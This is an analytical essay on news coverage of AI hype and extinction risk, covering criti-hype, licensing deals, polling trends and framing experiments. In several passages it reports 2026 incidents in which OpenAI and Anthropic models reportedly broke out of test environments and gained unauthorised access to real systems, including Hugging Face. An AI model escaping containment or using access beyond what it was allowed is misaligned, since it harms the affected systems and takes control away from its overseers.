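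Journalists have long favoured what is new and surprising. Ball quotes Kate Devlin of King's College London, who says warnings of extinction get huge coverage "because these kinds of things always do". After years of stories about progress, a report that AI has stalled is also surprising, so the same preference can lead to both overclaims and dismissals. The health studies are only partial evidence against the idea that only exaggeration sells, because they measured whether outlets ran a story, not how many people clicked on it.

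### Money in and around newsrooms

Some publishers now have a financial relationship with the companies they cover. OpenAI signed licensing deals with the Associated Press in 2023 and with the Financial Times and News Corp, which owns the Wall Street Journal, in 2024. The New York Times instead sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023. An editor might go easy on a partner or be harder on an opponent in court.

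The known facts don't clearly support that suspicion. The Journal was by far the most favourable of the three newspapers that Vicsek and colleagues studied, but their sample ended almost two years before News Corp's deal. The Associated Press had been licensing text to OpenAI for three years when it told reporters not to write that AI systems think, an instruction that annoyed people at OpenAI. A deal could still have less visible effects, such as editors not assigning some stories. To find those, researchers would need to compare the same newspaper's coverage before and after it signed.

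Charities with their own views on AI also pay for reporting on it. Hashim was grants director at Tarbell, which funds fellowships and grants for AI journalism, when he argued that newsrooms should take AGI far more seriously. Two of the Pulitzer Center's AI fellows co-wrote a guide that tells journalists to resist hype, which the center republished as *How To Report Better on Artificial Intelligence*. Funders with different worries are therefore paying for different kinds of stories. This probably affects which subjects get covered more than it affects the accuracy of individual articles.

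Sociologists who study expectations look at a broader flow of money. A laboratory promises a machine that will do most office work. An investor who believes the promise, or fears that a rival will, pays for the research. The laboratory hires more people and makes more announcements, reporters treat the announcements as signs of momentum, and the coverage reassures the next investor. All of this can happen even if the promise is false. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* describes one reason the cycle is hard to leave: talk of AGI makes it seem inevitable that if one company doesn't build it, another will.

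In this account, reporters take part in the cycle. *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (2026) argues that exaggerated news articles generate the attention and urgency that make up hype. The publicity around the perceptron and the robot Shakey gives this some historical support. Pessimism can affect share prices too, as it did after the MIT study of AI pilots. But the theory applies equally to promises that come true, so readers can't use it to judge whether a particular claim is an overclaim.

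### Do warnings advertise the product?

Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society, introduced the word "criti-hype" in 2021. *To Be, Or Not To Be?* (2024) defines it as criticism that depends on and adds to the hype about the technology it attacks. For example, someone who warns that a hiring program can detect applicants' private feelings has accepted its maker's claim that it can read emotions at all.

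Critics made the same charge against the extinction coverage that followed Coxon's resignation. Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), an essay by Richard Seymour, argues that insiders who warn of extinction are really claiming that their own work is supremely important and deserves unprecedented investment. Serazio (2026) is more careful in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*. He accepts that the risks may be real and the warnings sincere, but thinks the warnings still work as advertising, because a buyer will assume that a machine able to end civilisation can also handle email. *Views on AI aren't binary -- they're plural* (2023) lists further benefits to companies, such as influence over regulation and less attention to copyright and surveillance, and adds that media companies benefit too.

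The most detailed reply is *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026), which cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at large AI conferences, most of them academics. More than half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. Geoffrey Hinton, who helped to invent modern neural networks, left Google in 2023 to warn people. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, although that could have cost him $2 million in shares. Dario Amodei was debating the dangers of superintelligence in 2013, when he did not work in technology and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed. Yann LeCun runs an AI company and is not worried.

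Alexander has a stake in the argument, since he wrote the scenario *AI 2027* with Kokotajlo and others. But his facts are hard to reconcile with the claim that the warnings are marketing, and several critics of the coverage concede this. Karpf (2026), in *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in*, writes that the people giving the warnings believe them. He objects that they belong to one close-knit community whose members have talked each other into the same extreme conclusions. If he is right, fifty worried people at two laboratories do not hold fifty independent opinions. The survey partly addresses his objection because it reached well beyond that community, but it records what researchers fear, not what any system can do.

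Even if the warnings are sincere, Serazio's argument could still hold, because it is about their effect on investors and customers. Nobody seems to have measured that effect. Anthropic's shares went on sale in November 2026, in what the Associated Press called the biggest initial public offering ever, but investors also had the company's products and growth to consider. A test might compare orders or investment after prominent warnings with those after ordinary product news.

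The effect on sales also cannot show whether a warning is true. OpenAI's agents did break into Hugging Face, regardless of who gained from the publicity. A reporter who assumes that every alarming claim is an advertisement will sometimes dismiss a true one, as a few critics did. Jones (2026), in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, was right that journalists repeated round-number risks without asking for evidence. But he also wrote that there was no evidence of AI improving itself, weeks after Anthropic had estimated that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work. That estimate is evidence of AI improving itself, although Claude worked under human supervision and was far from redesigning itself unaided.

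Bode (2026), in *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'*, dismissed Coxon as someone who had been at Anthropic for four months. Two weeks earlier, Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, had pointed out that Coxon had also spent more than two years on a technical team at OpenAI. Marcus thinks Coxon's prediction is absurd, yet he handles Coxon as a source better than most of the coverage did. Coxon could testify to what people inside the two companies believed, but he had no special knowledge of whether humanity would survive. Marcus complains that the media too rarely make that distinction.

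### Is AGI the new climate change?

Hashim fears the opposite failure, in which reporters dismiss AGI as a marketing stunt. He argues that journalists made the same mistake when they spent decades balancing climate scientists against doubters, and that the public and politicians took climate change less seriously as a result. He wants newsrooms to assign more people to AGI and ask what a world with such systems should look like.

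The comparison with climate change is useful because it reminds reporters that a strange-sounding warning can be correct. But oil companies gained from doubt about climate change, so distrust of the industry would have rightly led a journalist to take the danger more seriously. AI companies issue many of the warnings themselves, so the same distrust is a poor guide, because it leads a journalist to play the danger down.

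Balance also means something different in AI coverage than in climate coverage. Giving equal space to climate doubters misrepresented a field that largely agreed. AI researchers do disagree, as Hinton and LeCun show, so an article that quotes both describes the field accurately. It should not treat the disagreement as a reason to ignore the subject. Hashim wrote in December 2024 that many people at AI companies expected AGI within two years. Those two years have passed, and whether they were right depends on which definition of AGI they had in mind.

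### What reporters can check

Kapoor and Narayanan drew up their list of eighteen pitfalls after analysing more than 50 articles from five publications, including the New York Times, CNN and the Financial Times. Four involve misleading comparisons with people, such as illustrating a story about financial software with a robot. Six are exaggerated or unsupported claims, two involve relying on self-interested sources, and six involve omitting or burying limitations. The list doesn't show how common each fault is, but an editor can apply it to a draft in a few minutes.

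"Eighteen pitfalls to beware of in AI journalism" appeared on 30 September 2022, two months before ChatGPT, and parts of it are out of date. One of its examples of an unjustified forecast is a 2021 sentence in the New York Times that chatbots "will eventually become truly conversational". The article did give no evidence, but the forecast came true within two years. The first pitfall is describing AI as acting independently of human supervision, or suggesting that it soon may. Avoiding this was good advice for stories about homework software, but a reporter who followed it in July 2026 could not have described the Hugging Face break-in. The list was also designed to catch hype, so it does little to catch dismissals.

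Reporters covering a new benchmark or demonstration can guard against both overclaiming and dismissal by asking a few questions. Each would have improved a story from the past few years.

| Question | Story it would have improved |
| --- | --- |
| Who chose the task, and what did people do along the way? | The Guardian's essay by "a robot" |
| How many attempts did it take, and who picked the one on show? | GPT-2's article about unicorns, from the tenth try |
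| What is the percentage a percentage of, and what counts as success? | "95% of AI pilots fail" |
| Has anyone outside the company repeated the result? | Watson's cancer treatment advice |
| Did the product fail, or the method, or every method? | "Self-driving cars are going nowhere" |
| Is there already a system that works differently? | "AI has hit a wall", two months after OpenAI released o1 |

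Whether such guidance changes what newspapers print is uncertain. A handbook for journalism teachers, *Reporting Artificial Intelligence*, reprints the eighteen pitfalls, which shows that people use the list but not that it works. The nearest evidence is from health news. *Claims of causality in health news* (Adams, Challenger and colleagues, 2019) reports a randomised trial of 312 press releases from nine British press offices. The researchers suggested edits, which the press offices could refuse. For some releases, the suggested wording matched the strength of the evidence, such as "may increase" for a correlation. For the control group, it was only a harmless synonym, such as "drink" for "beverage".

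Headlines matched the evidence in 56% of news stories when the researchers had suggested better wording and in 52% when they had not. The effect was small partly because many press officers in the control group were already writing cautiously. Caution did not reduce coverage, since 55% of releases in each group were covered. Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2020), in *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news*, found that the share of releases overstating a cause fell from 28% to 13% after the 2014 study appeared. They warn that the drop may be natural fluctuation, and the smaller fall in news stories was not statistically significant. These results suggest that correcting announcements is worthwhile, as well as training reporters, but AI companies have less reason than universities to accept corrections.

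A September 2019 CNN headline, "AI may be as effective as medical specialists at diagnosing disease", shows the kind of problems the checks can catch. The story was about a review of studies in which programs looked for signs of disease in medical images, which is only one part of a diagnosis. "AI" also makes many separate programs sound like one. According to *Eighteen pitfalls to beware of in AI journalism*, the post that introduced the checklist, the review found that fewer than 1% of papers on such tools followed robust reporting practices. Near the end, the story quoted an expert who said the real story was the "shoddy" standard of evaluation.

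A better headline, three words longer, would be "Software may match specialists at reading medical scans, but few studies test it properly". CNN's version also included "may", which the Cardiff researchers would have counted as cautious wording. But that word only hedged how well the software performed, and the headline's main error was about what the software did.

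## Does coverage change how dangerous people think AI is?

In experiments, people who have just read an article about AI's risks rate AI as more harmful than people who have not. The link is much harder to show outside experiments. Americans' concern that AI could end humanity fell for nearly two years after a wave of warnings in spring 2023, and it began to rise again more than a year before the next big wave of warnings, in September 2026.

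Experiments give the best evidence of cause because they assign articles to readers at random, so the groups should otherwise be alike. Surveys that compare people with different news habits can't ensure this, since people choose their own news. Polls that repeat the same question show when opinion changed, but a lot besides news coverage usually changes between polls.

### When researchers choose the article

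The fullest experiment appeared in the journal Science Communication in 2025. In May 2024, a team funded by Georgia State University randomly assigned American adults to three groups. Everyone read a one-sentence definition of AI, and the control group read nothing more. The second group also read a 426-word mock news article headed "The Benefits of AI: Better Lives for Us All". The third group read an article of about the same length that covered the same topics but focused on what could go wrong. For example, the positive article promised lessons tailored to each student, while the negative one warned that students might stop learning to write. All three groups then answered the same questions on scales from 1 to 7.

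| Question | Benefits article, compared with control group | Risks article, compared with control group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How good AI's effect on jobs, health care, safety, education and quality of life will be | +0.40 | −0.80 |
| Whether AI's benefits outweigh its risks | +0.24 | −0.67 |
| Support for developing AI further | +0.24 | −0.67 |
| Importance of federal regulation | No clear effect | +0.21 |
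| Whether scientists should understand all the possible problems before releasing more AI | No clear effect | +0.31 |

The risks article moved opinion at least twice as far as the benefits article. A shift of 0.80 is about 13% of the scale's range, which is large for a 405-word article. The effect on support for regulation was about a quarter as large. The second and third rows contain identical figures, which could be a coincidence or an error in the write-up.

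A weakness in the design may have inflated these effects. The team removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, but this rule couldn't apply to the control group, which had no article to read. The final groups contained 829 readers of the benefits article, 877 readers of the risks article and 1,330 people in the control group. If the rule explains why the control group was so much larger, the experiment partly compares patient readers with everybody, and patient readers may already care more about the subject.

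The risks article also combined many arguments, from surveillance to unfeeling robots, so it is unclear which ones changed readers' opinions. The team asked its questions straight after people had read the article, and the 0.80 shift in opinion may reverse within a week, particularly if readers then see a positive story about the same technology.

Shorter messages seem to have less effect. In 2021, Bingaman and colleagues showed Americans a single sentence about AI, along with pictures. Support for developing AI was 59% among people who read that it could solve many of the world's problems, 55% among those who read that it could end humanity, and 58% among those who read neither. The Georgia State team thinks its effects were larger because its articles were as detailed as real news, which is plausible, but the two experiments also used different samples and questions. In Belgium, Kleizen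 and colleagues (2023) found that people's existing attitudes to government, privacy and AI mattered more than the information the researchers gave them.

In an experiment by Choi (2023), people saw greater risks in AI, but not greater benefits, when Choi described its effects as close at hand rather than in the distant future. A headline that presents a forecast as a present fact, for example by dropping "within five years", may therefore make a story more frightening without making it more hopeful.

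### An experiment that found almost nothing

Obozintsev got a very different result in *From Skynet to Siri* (2018), her master's thesis at the University of Delaware. She made four edited versions of a New York Times article about software that recognises emotions from faces. One described the benefits, such as better medical treatment. Another described the dangers, such as insurers charging more to customers who seem depressed. The third included both and the fourth neither. In March 2018, 176 students each read one version and answered questions about their feelings and opinions.

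The versions made no detectable difference to how safe the students thought AI was, whether they expected it to do more harm than good, or how much they worried that it could threaten human existence. The one exception was that students whose article included both benefits and dangers felt more hopeful and enthusiastic. Obozintsev suggests that addressing people's fears while describing the benefits may be a good way to win them over.

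That is a lot to conclude from one result. The experiment measured about a dozen outcomes and tested each for the effect of the benefits, the dangers and the two together, so chance alone would probably have produced one or two findings as strong as this one. The null results are also weak evidence, because with only about 44 students reading each version, the experiment could have missed an effect of moderate size.

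The gap between the two experiments may also come from what their articles covered. Both experiments asked about AI in general, but only the Georgia State articles were about AI in general, while Obozintsev's was about one piece of software. Her students may reasonably have declined to judge all AI by one emotion-reading program. If so, a story about a single-task system might do little to change people's view of AI unless the reporter presents the system as an example of something bigger, as British newspapers did in building up what Brennen and colleagues call pseudo-AGI. Nobody appears to have tested this.

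### Do extinction stories distract people from present harms?

Many critics of AI extinction warnings believe the warnings draw attention away from harm AI already does, such as biased loan decisions. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in three experiments, published in 2025, with 10,800 participants in total. They showed people news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society, or described its benefits.

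The catastrophe headlines made participants more concerned about catastrophe and no less concerned about present harms. Participants also worried much more about present harms than about catastrophe. So the distraction theory is wrong about what individual readers believe, at least in the minutes after they read a headline.

Attention to extinction risk could still displace attention to present harms in newsrooms and parliaments. A person can worry about biased software and rogue machines at the same time, but newspapers have limited front-page space, and the time a committee spends on extinction is unavailable for problems such as biased loan decisions. The experiments also reminded people of present harms by asking about them directly, whereas a reader who sees only extinction stories for a month gets no such reminder.

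None of these experiments varied how general or autonomous the system in the story seemed. The "Dr. A.I." experiment did change the wording about a chatbot's agency, but it measured whom people blamed, not how dangerous they thought AI was. To find out whether overclaims mislead people, researchers could give one group the accurate headline about the pharmacists' exam and another the "as good as your pharmacist" version, then ask both groups what else they think the system can do.

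### Why surveys of readers can't show direction

Other researchers survey people about the media they use and their views on AI. Suppose a survey found that people who follow technology news every day are twice as likely as others to expect AGI within ten years. The news may have persuaded them, or they may follow it because they already expected AGI. A job in software could also lead someone both to follow the news and to expect AGI.

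Researchers usually adjust for age, education, income and politics, which removes some of these rival explanations. But they can adjust only for what they measured. If the survey didn't ask about people's jobs, working in software could still explain part of the result. Interviewing the same people twice helps more, because the researcher can see whether the reading or the belief came first. Even then, something else, such as a new job, may have changed both.

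Polls have found more concern about AI among people who use it, but they don't show that using it causes the concern. In April 2023, YouGov found that 63% of Americans who used AI tools somewhat or very often were at least somewhat concerned that AI would end humanity, against 37% of those who never used them. Using the tools may have frightened people, but it is at least as likely that those who tried them in the first months after ChatGPT's release were unusually interested in AI and had read more of the warnings. MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* reports a late 2024 survey of 1,110 adults in which 36% of all respondents, and 49% of those who said they knew a great deal about AI, were concerned about it ending humanity. Learning about AI may have worried the second group, or they may have read about it because they were already worried.

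The effects of news are also hard to separate from those of entertainment. Before running her experiment, Obozintsev read 64 news items about AI from three newspapers and CNN. Nine of them mentioned fictional machines, most often those of the Terminator films or HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, and five of those nine were about technology escaping control. When her students wrote down what AI brought to mind, some also mentioned threatening computers and killer robots. A survey could ask people separately how much news and how much science fiction they consume, but the answers might not separate the two influences, because someone who has never seen a Terminator film may have read about the Terminator in the New York Times.

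### The first wave, spring 2023

On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. The letter warned of "profound risks to society and humanity", and more than a thousand people signed it, including Elon Musk. At the end of May several hundred researchers and executives, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Ryazanov and colleagues found that warnings were already taking up a growing share of AI coverage when the letter and statement appeared.

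Twelve days after the open letter, YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 Americans how concerned they were that AI might "cause the end of the human race on Earth". YouGov has since repeated the question, so this is the most useful series on the subject.

| When YouGov asked | Very concerned | Somewhat concerned | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 April 2023 | 19% | 27% | 46% |
| 20 November 2023 | 18% | 25% | 43% |
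| March 2025 | | | 37% |
| 27–30 June 2025 | 16% | 27% | 43% |

The series has no reading from before the letter, so it can't show whether the letter raised concern. The table does show that concern had slipped by November, when YouGov (2023) asked again and the share who were not concerned at all had grown from 17% to 23%. Concern then fell further, to 36% in late 2024, according to a survey reported by MarketingProfs that used almost the same wording.

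If the warnings of spring 2023 did frighten people, the fear seems to have faded even though AI stayed in the news. Extinction in particular may have received less attention after 2023, or people may have got used to chatbots that mostly did things like write emails. The polls can't separate these explanations.

Between March and June 2025, concern rose by six points. YouGov (2025) gives a margin of error of about four points for the June survey of 1,112 people, and if the March survey was similar, a gap of six points would arise by chance about one time in 25. Another question from the same polls makes the rise more convincing. The share of Americans who expected AI to affect society negatively rose from 34% in December 2024 to 40% in March, 41% in April and 47% in June. Nothing on the scale of the 2023 letters happened in those months.

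Worries about AI don't all move together, either. In August 2024, 48% of employed Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in their industry. By June 2025, that share had fallen to 31%, even though people had become gloomier about society as a whole. The idea that the press frightens the public about AI can't easily explain both changes.

### What does "concerned" mean?

The 46% figure from April 2023 may overstate how many Americans feared that AI would end humanity. YouGov's survey asked about nine possible causes of human extinction, and one in ten Americans was at least somewhat concerned about all nine. When asked how likely each cause was to wipe out humanity, 44% thought AI was at least somewhat likely to do so, compared with 70% for nuclear weapons and 25% for an alien invasion.

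The question is also ambiguous. One person may say "very concerned" because they think extinction is likely, and another because they think it is very unlikely but so terrible that any chance is concerning. Both answers are reasonable, and the pollster counts them as the same.

Eleven days after YouGov's survey, the research group Rethink Priorities polled 2,444 Americans, partly to check YouGov's findings. It estimated that 72% of adults worried little or not at all about AI's negative effects. Only 9% thought it at least moderately likely that AI would cause extinction within ten years, and 22% within fifty. About 4% picked AI as the most likely of five threats to humanity. The results differed from YouGov's because the pollsters asked different questions, not because the public had calmed down.

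This is why nobody should join polls with different wording into a trend. *What does the public think about AI*, an overview by the Oxford research organisation GovAI, similarly finds that the balance between optimism and concern in Britain and America varies between surveys.

### The second wave, September 2026

The wave of September 2026 followed real incidents that summer. According to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic announced about a week apart that their models had broken out of test environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. On 8 September Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was resigning from Anthropic. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" and said that some people working on AI thought it could threaten human life by the end of the decade.

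Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that the warning became far more explosive when Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, publicly backed it. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans," Hubinger wrote, and put the odds of human extinction within the next decade at over 10%. Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei called for slower development of advanced AI, while President Trump dismissed the fears. Critics accused reporters of repeating the insiders' claims without testing them.

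An Associated Press report in Fortune said that Coxon's posts had reached more than 100 million people overnight. Axios, more carefully, reported over 110 million views. One person can account for several views, and X has users all over the world, so neither figure measures how many Americans read the warning. Many of the Americans who did read it saw it on X rather than in a newspaper, so this wave is hard to credit to journalists alone.

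Pollsters went to work within days.

| Poll | What the pollster asked about | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Politico and Public First, 13–15 September | The risk that advanced AI will eventually destroy humanity | 63% saw at least a moderate risk |
| CBS News, published 18 September | AI models acting on their own to harm people | Most were worried |
| YouGov, 18–21 September | How serious AI's risks are | "Very serious" for 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans |
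| Quinnipiac, published 30 September | Future AI systems potentially threatening human survival | 73% were very or somewhat concerned |
| AP-NORC, published 8 October | The speed of AI's development | 64% thought it too fast |

*Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (The Express Tribune, 2026) reports that the Politico poll surveyed 2,064 adults. The 63% who saw a risk included 17% of respondents who thought the destruction of humanity "almost certain", 20% who saw a significant risk and 26% who saw a moderate one. About half of respondents thought that AI leaders who warn of extinction believe what they say, while 26% thought the warnings were marketing. The public was therefore less cynical about these warnings than many critics are.

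People believed AI company leaders were sincere, although they don't much like them. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 74% of Americans had little or no trust in these leaders. It also found that 73% were concerned about a threat to human survival, with 38% very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned.

Quinnipiac's 73% is 30 points higher than YouGov's 43% from fifteen months earlier, in June 2025. Part of that increase may be real, but the polls asked different questions. YouGov asked whether AI will "cause the end of the human race", while Quinnipiac asked whether future systems "could potentially threaten human survival". The second is much easier to be concerned about, since a threat to survival need not end in extinction. Quinnipiac also recorded no opinion only when respondents volunteered it, which 2% did, whereas 11% of YouGov's respondents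 in November 2023 were unsure.

Poll results also depend on how many options respondents are given. When Politico's pollster offered a choice between pausing AI development and continuing it, 48% chose to pause and 31% to continue. Quinnipiac offered four options, and 30% wanted companies to stop until someone could evaluate the safety of powerful systems, while 47% wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise reported in its headline that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. A reporter could therefore write that nearly half of Americans want a pause or that Americans don't want one, depending on whether they had seen only the Politico poll or only the CBS poll.

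After a month of headlines about rogue agents, 52% of people polled by Quinnipiac still said they worried more about humans using AI to do harm, while 33% worried more about autonomous AI agents. Reporters often describe "AI" as a single threatening force, but most of the public could evidently still tell a tool from an agent when asked to choose.

### Did anything move after 8 September?

Only a question asked in the same words before and after the wave can show whether it changed opinion, and pollsters asked few of these. The clearest is Quinnipiac's. In September, 53% of Americans thought AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, and 34% thought the opposite. Quinnipiac describes this as little changed from its poll of 30 March. The March release (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026) had already reported that a growing number of people expected more harm than good, so the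 rise came before the wave, and opinion changed little over the months that included the summer's incidents and Coxon's warning.

This null result is useful, but it applies only to a narrow question. Someone who becomes convinced that AI might kill everyone by 2036 may still expect it to help with everyday tasks such as finding recipes next week, so the poll doesn't show that fear of extinction stayed level.

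YouGov's headlines suggest that worry about AI is rising. It published its survey of 18–21 September as *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), and its British office responded to the same week's warnings with *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*. Even if worry did rise in both countries, it could have risen at any time since pollsters last asked. If they last asked before July, both the break-in at Hugging Face and Coxon's resignation happened in between.

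The effect of a sudden story is easier to isolate when the story breaks partway through a poll, which can happen because some polls stay open for a week or more. A researcher can then compare people who answered on 6 and 7 September with people who answered the same questions on 9 and 10 September. Little else would have changed in three days, although people who answer a poll early differ somewhat from those who answer late. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison for the September wave.

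The next best prospect is the survey in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania. The centre put the same core questions to about 1,300 adults in February and March 2026 and again between 16 June and 19 July. The second round ended seven weeks before Coxon's post. If the centre runs a third round, comparing it with the first two would show whether concern jumped in the autumn or followed the existing trend.

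### Using AI, and reading about what it did

People's own experience of AI could account for some of the change in opinion that seems to come from coverage. In June 2025, about a third of Americans used AI tools at least weekly, according to YouGov. Of those, 51% expected AI to have a positive effect on society and 27% a negative one. Among all adults, 26% expected a positive effect and 47% a negative one.

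Regular users were more hopeful about society in 2025, while frequent users in 2023 were more worried about extinction. These findings come from different questions and don't conflict, because someone can think AI is both very useful and very dangerous. Still, direct use is a poor explanation for the changes in YouGov's extinction series. If using AI made people fear it, concern should have risen as ChatGPT spread through offices and schools in 2023 and 2024, but it fell.

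Real incidents are probably more likely to change people's views. In early June 2026, a poll of 3,008 registered voters for The Argument, an American political magazine, found that about a quarter thought extinction from AI was likely, but only 6% named AI among their two most important issues. When the magazine's staff discussed the poll, Kobe Yank-Jacobs worried that it would take a crisis to make AI matter more to the public. They compared this with the end of the constitutional right to abortion in 2022, which hurt Republicans far more than earlier polls had suggested, because people react differently once a theoretical danger becomes real. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face a few weeks later, so the poll doesn't show whether that incident changed opinion.

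Almost nobody experienced that break-in directly, so most people learned of it through news coverage. This makes it hard to tell whether the coverage informed people or misled them. Some may have grown more worried because reporters accurately told them that agents had escaped a test, and others because they read a headline claiming that OpenAI's technology had a mind of its own. A poll would record both groups as "very concerned". Only an experiment that gave people either the accurate account or the exaggerated one could separate the two effects.

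### Why liberals and conservatives moved apart

In the US, liberals have become much more worried about AI ending humanity, while conservatives have not. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about this in 2023, compared with 61% and 44% in 2026. The nineteen-point rise among liberals is far too large to be sampling error. If liberals make up about a quarter of adults, that rise alone would add nearly five points to the national figure.

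It is unclear from YouGov's summary whether the 2026 interviews took place before or after Coxon's post, so the rise can't be attributed to the September wave. At least some of the gap between the parties is older than that wave. In a survey YouGov published by March 2026, 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans were concerned that a technology would end the human race, though that question did not mention AI and so belongs to a different series.

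After the wave, every poll that split people by party found a similar gap. In the Politico poll, 70% of people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, compared with 60% of Trump voters. In YouGov's poll, Democrats and Republicans differed by 24 points on whether the risks were "very serious".

If coverage alone drove concern, liberals and conservatives should have moved in roughly the same direction, since the big stories reached both. One explanation for why they didn't is that people take their cue from politicians. In 2023 a Democrat was president, and neither party had a settled position on AI. By 2026 Trump was arguing against any slowdown because of competition with China. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that 67% of adults disapproved of his handling of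 AI. His promotion of the technology gives liberals who distrust him a new reason to worry about it and conservatives who trust him a reason not to.

Coverage might still play a part, because liberals and conservatives don't read the same things. Vicsek and colleagues found that in the year before ChatGPT, the Wall Street Journal's articles on AI were twice as likely as the Washington Post's to be mainly about benefits. The two groups' views could have drifted apart partly because the coverage in their newspapers and on their television channels did. To test that, a researcher would need to know what each person had read or watched, and would still have to account for people choosing news that suits them.

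Views of AI also vary with politics in Britain. In a report on the British Social Attitudes survey, Perez and Dutta (2025) found that people with right-wing views were more likely to see the benefits of a range of AI applications.

The first round of research in Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) tested the argument that people should worry about catastrophe because Musk, Altman and Amodei, who run AI companies, had warned of it. Liberals found the argument fairly convincing and conservatives did not. This round took place before Coxon resigned, but his warning was much the same, with an insider vouching for the danger.

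The consultancy also tested support for six policies, including a "kill switch" for use in a crisis, stricter export controls on AI chips, and letting states pass AI safety laws if Congress does nothing. People supported them whether or not they worried about a catastrophe.

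## Does coverage move legislators to act?

News coverage can help bring AI to legislators' attention, but nobody has shown that it makes them pass laws. Congress passed no law on the safety of advanced AI after the warnings of spring 2023. After a second wave of warnings in September 2026, dozens of members called for urgent action. By early December some had written stronger bills than before, but Congress had passed none of them.

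Agenda-setting research examines whether politicians spend more time on an issue when it gets more news coverage. Politicians can spend that time posting on X, writing a letter, holding a hearing or introducing a bill. None of these changes the law, so a study that finds more posts is not evidence of more legislation.

### Who follows whom?

One method compares time series, which are counts taken at regular intervals. A researcher might count newspaper articles and politicians' posts about AI every week, then test whether the two rise together. The researcher first has to allow for each series' own trend, because any two things that grew over the same years will look connected. Articles about AI and sales of electric cars, for example, both rose in the late 2010s.

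For *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers* (2024), Daniel Schiff, a political scientist at Purdue University, collected 4.9 million public tweets with the hashtag #AI, 1,477 tweets about AI by members of Congress, and 5,773 New York Times articles containing "artificial intelligence", all from 2017 to 2019. He used keyword lists to mark which of them mentioned innovation, ethics or international competition.

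His first test looked for links within the same week. For Congress and the public, the equation is C = βP + n, where C is how much Congress tweeted that week, P is how much the public tweeted, β is the strength of the link, and n is whatever the public's tweets don't explain. The model lets n drift from week to week, so it doesn't treat a slow rise in both series as a link. The table shows how one group's output changed when another's was one standard deviation (a typical amount of variation) above its usual level.

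| Busier group | Other group | Other group's extra output that week | Probability of a link this strong by chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Public | Congress | 22.4% | 0.3% |
| Congress | Public | 2.4% | 0.2% |
| New York Times | Congress | 13.1% | 2.4% |
| Congress | New York Times | 8.5% | 1% |
| New York Times | Public | −0.1% | 90% |
| Public | New York Times | 0.9% | 83% |

The last column shows equally strong evidence in both directions, so the gap between 22.4% and 2.4% in the first two rows doesn't show that the public leads Congress. A same-week link looks much the same whichever group the equation puts first. The percentages differ mainly because a few extra tweets change Congress's small weekly total a lot but barely change the public's 31,000. Schiff's figures for Congress may also be too high, because his baseline of 6.66 tweets a week is below the nine or so that his total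 implies.

His second test is more informative because it predicts each group's output from what all three groups produced in the previous two weeks. Congress tweeted more about AI after the public did, but the public did not follow Congress. The Times's estimated influence on Congress was smaller, and its margin of error included zero. This is weak evidence that the newspaper led Congress, even on something as easy as tweeting.

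The public in this study was made up of people who used the hashtag #AI before ChatGPT existed, and they were not typical Americans. Schiff cites an earlier study of 100 policy topics by Barberá and colleagues, which found that the general public did not lead Congress, although politically engaged groups had a modest influence.

Congress can also influence the press. When a senator calls a hearing, reporters write about it, other members comment on the articles, and those comments become news too. In September 2026, Axios was the first to obtain a letter in which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal asked congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). The senators didn't need a reporter to persuade the leaders, so the letter may also have been meant to attract coverage. An outside event, such as an accident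 caused by an AI system, can also prompt articles and speeches in the same week without either causing the other.

### Did anyone lead Congress on ethics?

The share of Congress's AI tweets containing ethical keywords rose from almost zero at the start of 2017 to about half by the end of 2019, but Schiff found that the public did not clearly lead this change. A busy week of public tweets about ethics was associated with 13.1% more ethics tweets from Congress, and a link that strong would arise by chance about 15% of the time. For innovation, the increase was 20.2%, and a link that strong would arise by chance 1.5% of the time. Schiff concludes that policymakers may listen to the public only when it talks about the economy.

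That conclusion is stronger than the data allow. Congress posted only 413 tweets about AI ethics in three years, so the study could easily have missed a real effect. The keyword method was also poorly suited to newspapers. It marked 90% of the Times's AI articles as mentioning innovation and 68% as mentioning ethics, because a long article is likely to contain at least one of the keywords. With so many articles marked, the results are little help in identifying which weeks were different.

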